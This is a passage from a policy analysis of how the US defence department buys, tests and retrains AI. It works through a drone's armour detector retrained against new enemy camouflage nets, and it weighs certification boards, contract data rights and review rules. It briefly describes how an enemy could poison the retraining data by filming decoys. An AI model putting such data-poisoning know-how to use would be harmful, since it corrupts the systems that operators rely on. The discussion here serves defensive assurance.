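The pathway was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from AI rather than from vague software rules in general. In the support row, an office may treat a retrained model as an ordinary update and skip the checks it needs, especially since a new model typically requires no new authorization.

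Lugo and Davis rated the guidance highly on testing because it covers performance that varies with conditions. But Courtney finds that the department's manual for testing AI does not require a red team to attack the model. A detector could therefore pass its tests in rain, dust and darkness, then fail against a net designed to deceive it.

The co-author with experience of defence buying assigned all the ratings alone, and another expert might have rated some items differently. The study also didn't follow a real program, and a good office may fill these gaps itself. The study is therefore better evidence of what the rules omit than of how often programs go wrong.

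Lugo and Davis propose a new branch of the pathway for AI. It would require an annex on training and test data, a record connecting each release to the data and weights behind it, and written conditions for retraining, returning to an older model and seeking authorization again. The conditions for retraining seem the most urgent, because an office that hasn't settled who may approve a new model before a crisis will have to do so under pressure.

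### How the services differ

Courtney compares how three services buy AI. The Navy has its own software factory and a task force that tries out commercial uncrewed boats at sea, but it designed both for naval warfare. The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the most structured guide to buying AI, but Air Force program offices don't have to follow it. The Army usually buys AI as part of a particular vehicle or aircraft, so two offices may pay for similar detectors that don't work together.

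Each service also sets its own standards of evidence. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy's testers needn't accept or even read the results before testing it again. Meanwhile, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department in a January 2026 memo to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The memo created a board that can waive some rules, but Courtney objects that the board deals with delays one at a time, after they occur.

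Courtney's alternative is a joint board that would certify models in three tiers:

- Office tools such as chatbots would go through automated checks within 72 hours.
- Models that support a mission, such as those that predict repairs, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them.
- Targeting and other safety-critical models would need a full assurance case, which all the services would accept.

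Matching the work to the risk is sensible, and a shared decision would avoid repeated tests. But the proposal would speed up approval most for chatbots and least for a drone's detector, because the detector would fall into the strictest tier, for which Courtney sets no time limit. The board could solve this by certifying a detector fully once and agreeing in advance which later changes need only a shorter check.

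Courtney gives no cost estimate and expects the services, especially the Navy's testers, to resist. To reassure them, Courtney would return authority to the services if the board missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months.

### Retraining a detector against new camouflage

In a memo on 30 September, Hegseth asked for a procurement system that produces "the ability to adapt in combat" (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*).

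A unit sends 40 of Larkfield's drones a day against armoured vehicles, and the drones' detector finds 90% of the vehicles. The enemy then covers its vehicles with a new kind of net, and the rate falls to 55%. Larkfield retrains the detector on 3,000 images from recent drone video. In the company's own tests, the new version finds 85% of the covered vehicles.

| What to check again | What a computer can do | What people still have to do | What could happen if the team skips it |
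|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Compare hashes, remove duplicates and flag unusual images | Confirm where the video came from and check a sample of labels | The detector learns from enemy decoys labelled as real tanks |
| Robustness | Rerun stored images of old camouflage, friendly vehicles, civilian trucks and known attacks | Fly against real vehicles under similar nets | The detector finds covered tanks but also marks covered farm trucks |
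| Integration | Convert the model for the drone's processor, measure its speed and replay recorded flights | Fly several drones with the complete software | The detector runs too slowly to follow a moving vehicle |
| Signature | Hash and sign the tested file, and raise its release number | Approve the use of the signing key | The drones receive a different file from the one that passed |
| Authorization | Gather the results and compare them with agreed limits | Decide whether the change falls within the existing approval | Nobody with authority has accepted the new risk |

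The data check matters more than usual because the enemy controls what Larkfield's new images show. The enemy could park decoys under the nets and let drones film them.

Most of the automated work could take only hours. The flights take longer, but the Army can reduce the delay by keeping test vehicles and a range ready and by collecting samples of enemy nets as they appear.

Waiting has a cost that the unit can estimate. The new detector would find 30 percentage points more of the vehicles, or

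40 × (0.85 − 0.55) = 12 more each day

If the unit loses a drone whenever the detector misses, each miss wastes $7,750 at Drone Dominance prices for a long-range drone and its munition. At 12 misses a day, the unit would lose $93,000 a day, or about $8.4 million over a three-month authorization. The armoured vehicles that survive would do the unit far more harm than the wasted money, and the enemy might have changed its nets again by the end of the three months.

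Skipping a check can also cause harm. Suppose the new detector has learned to treat any large net or tarpaulin as a sign of armour. Each drone passes five other vehicles on its way, so the unit's drones see 200 a day. If the share wrongly marked as armour rises from 1% to 4%, the detector makes six more false identifications a day. An operator can reject them while the video link works, but not when a drone continues alone after jamming.

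A two-day robustness test would delay 24 correct detections and could prevent six false ones a day for as long as the model stayed in service. Commanders can't decide whether to run the test from these numbers alone, because missing a tank and attacking a farmer's truck are different kinds of harm. They should decide in advance which errors they will accept, so that engineers don't have to make that judgment during an emergency.

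The unit can also reduce the risk by giving the new detector to a few crews first and requiring an operator to confirm each target. The old detector should stay available, since it may still work better on vehicles without nets.

### Reconciling speed with assurance

Continuous authorization would help Larkfield most. The authorising official approves the team's build process, monitoring and cyber defences, and the team can then release updates that pass agreed checks without a new decision each time. But if those checks cover only code, a poisoned detector could reach the drones faster than before. The checks should also include the data and robustness tests in the table, and a model whose results fall outside agreed limits should go back to the official.

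Neither Courtney nor Lugo and Davis measure how continuous authorization has affected security. A program office that wants to know should compare how many faulty releases reached users and how quickly the team withdrew them, as well as waiting times.

The Software Fast Track, which the department announced in spring 2025, is meant to shorten the wait for a first authorization. Under the plan, suppliers would provide SBOMs and outside assessments, and AI tools would help officials review them. This could save months on a mapping program built from well-known libraries. It would do less for Larkfield, because an ordinary SBOM doesn't show what was in the images it bought. To show that the scheme works, the department would need to speed up approvals and also have specialists re-examine a sample of approved products and report how many serious flaws the quick review missed.

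The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, sets rules for both ordinary and AI-assisted software. Programs must supply machine-readable evidence of what their software contains and how they built it. Authorising officials must accept such evidence from other parts of the department, which should reduce the repeated reviews that Courtney criticises. Independent government testers must still examine the software periodically, in addition to the automated checks.

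The instruction treats code written by AI as "unverified input". Developers remain responsible for it, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. If Larkfield used a coding assistant to rewrite the software that passes detections to the drone's tracker, an engineer would have to review the change. The rule is sound, but it adds work where AI saves the most time. A tired engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day gives little protection, so programs should also measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

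The instruction is less precise about learned components. Programs must set performance benchmarks for each use of AI, meet them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. They must also record the models and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". That wording clearly covers Larkfield's coding assistant, but less clearly covers the images used to train the detector. Monitoring is also difficult because an attack drone doesn't return with its recordings, and jamming may cut its video link. The instruction exempts software developed with research and early prototype funding until it enters acquisition or operational use. It has been in force for only three months, which is too short to show whether it improves security.

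Larkfield's contract could prevent a quick update even if every official approves it. For the second Drone Dominance round, S2MARTS gives the government only "limited rights" to technical data, which means the government can use the data itself but generally can't let another company use it without the supplier's permission. The clause doesn't mention model weights or training images. If Larkfield were busy or bankrupt when the nets appeared, the Army might have no right to ask a competitor to retrain the detector and no images to retrain it on.

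A better contract would state who holds the weights, images, labels and training code, and who may use them for retraining. It would also set a deadline for delivering a retrained model and specify the tests it must pass. Lugo and Davis point to a 2025 White House budget office memo that recommends terms for continued testing, independent evaluation and returning to an earlier version. The memo excludes national security systems, which include weapons, so a drone program can borrow these terms but doesn't have to.

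Courtney proposes a standard contract clause that would let every service use, modify and test the AI that any one of them buys. Courtney acknowledges that some companies would refuse to bid or would charge more. The Army could limit the cost by buying retraining rights only for models it expects an enemy to study and evade.

All these practices depend on people who can judge the evidence. If Larkfield reports that its new detector finds 85% of covered vehicles, an experienced reviewer will ask whether the test images came from the same flights as the training images. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so such a test would mostly measure how well the detector had memorised its training data. The department's test manual requires independent government data for this reason, but people still have to collect and label that data and notice when a supplier's result looks too good.

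Courtney proposes a mandatory certificate in buying AI for staff in all the services. A course would give them a shared vocabulary, but the department couldn't tell from attendance figures whether they can spot a bad test. It could find out by giving them supplier reports, some with deliberate faults, and counting how many faults they find before and after the course.
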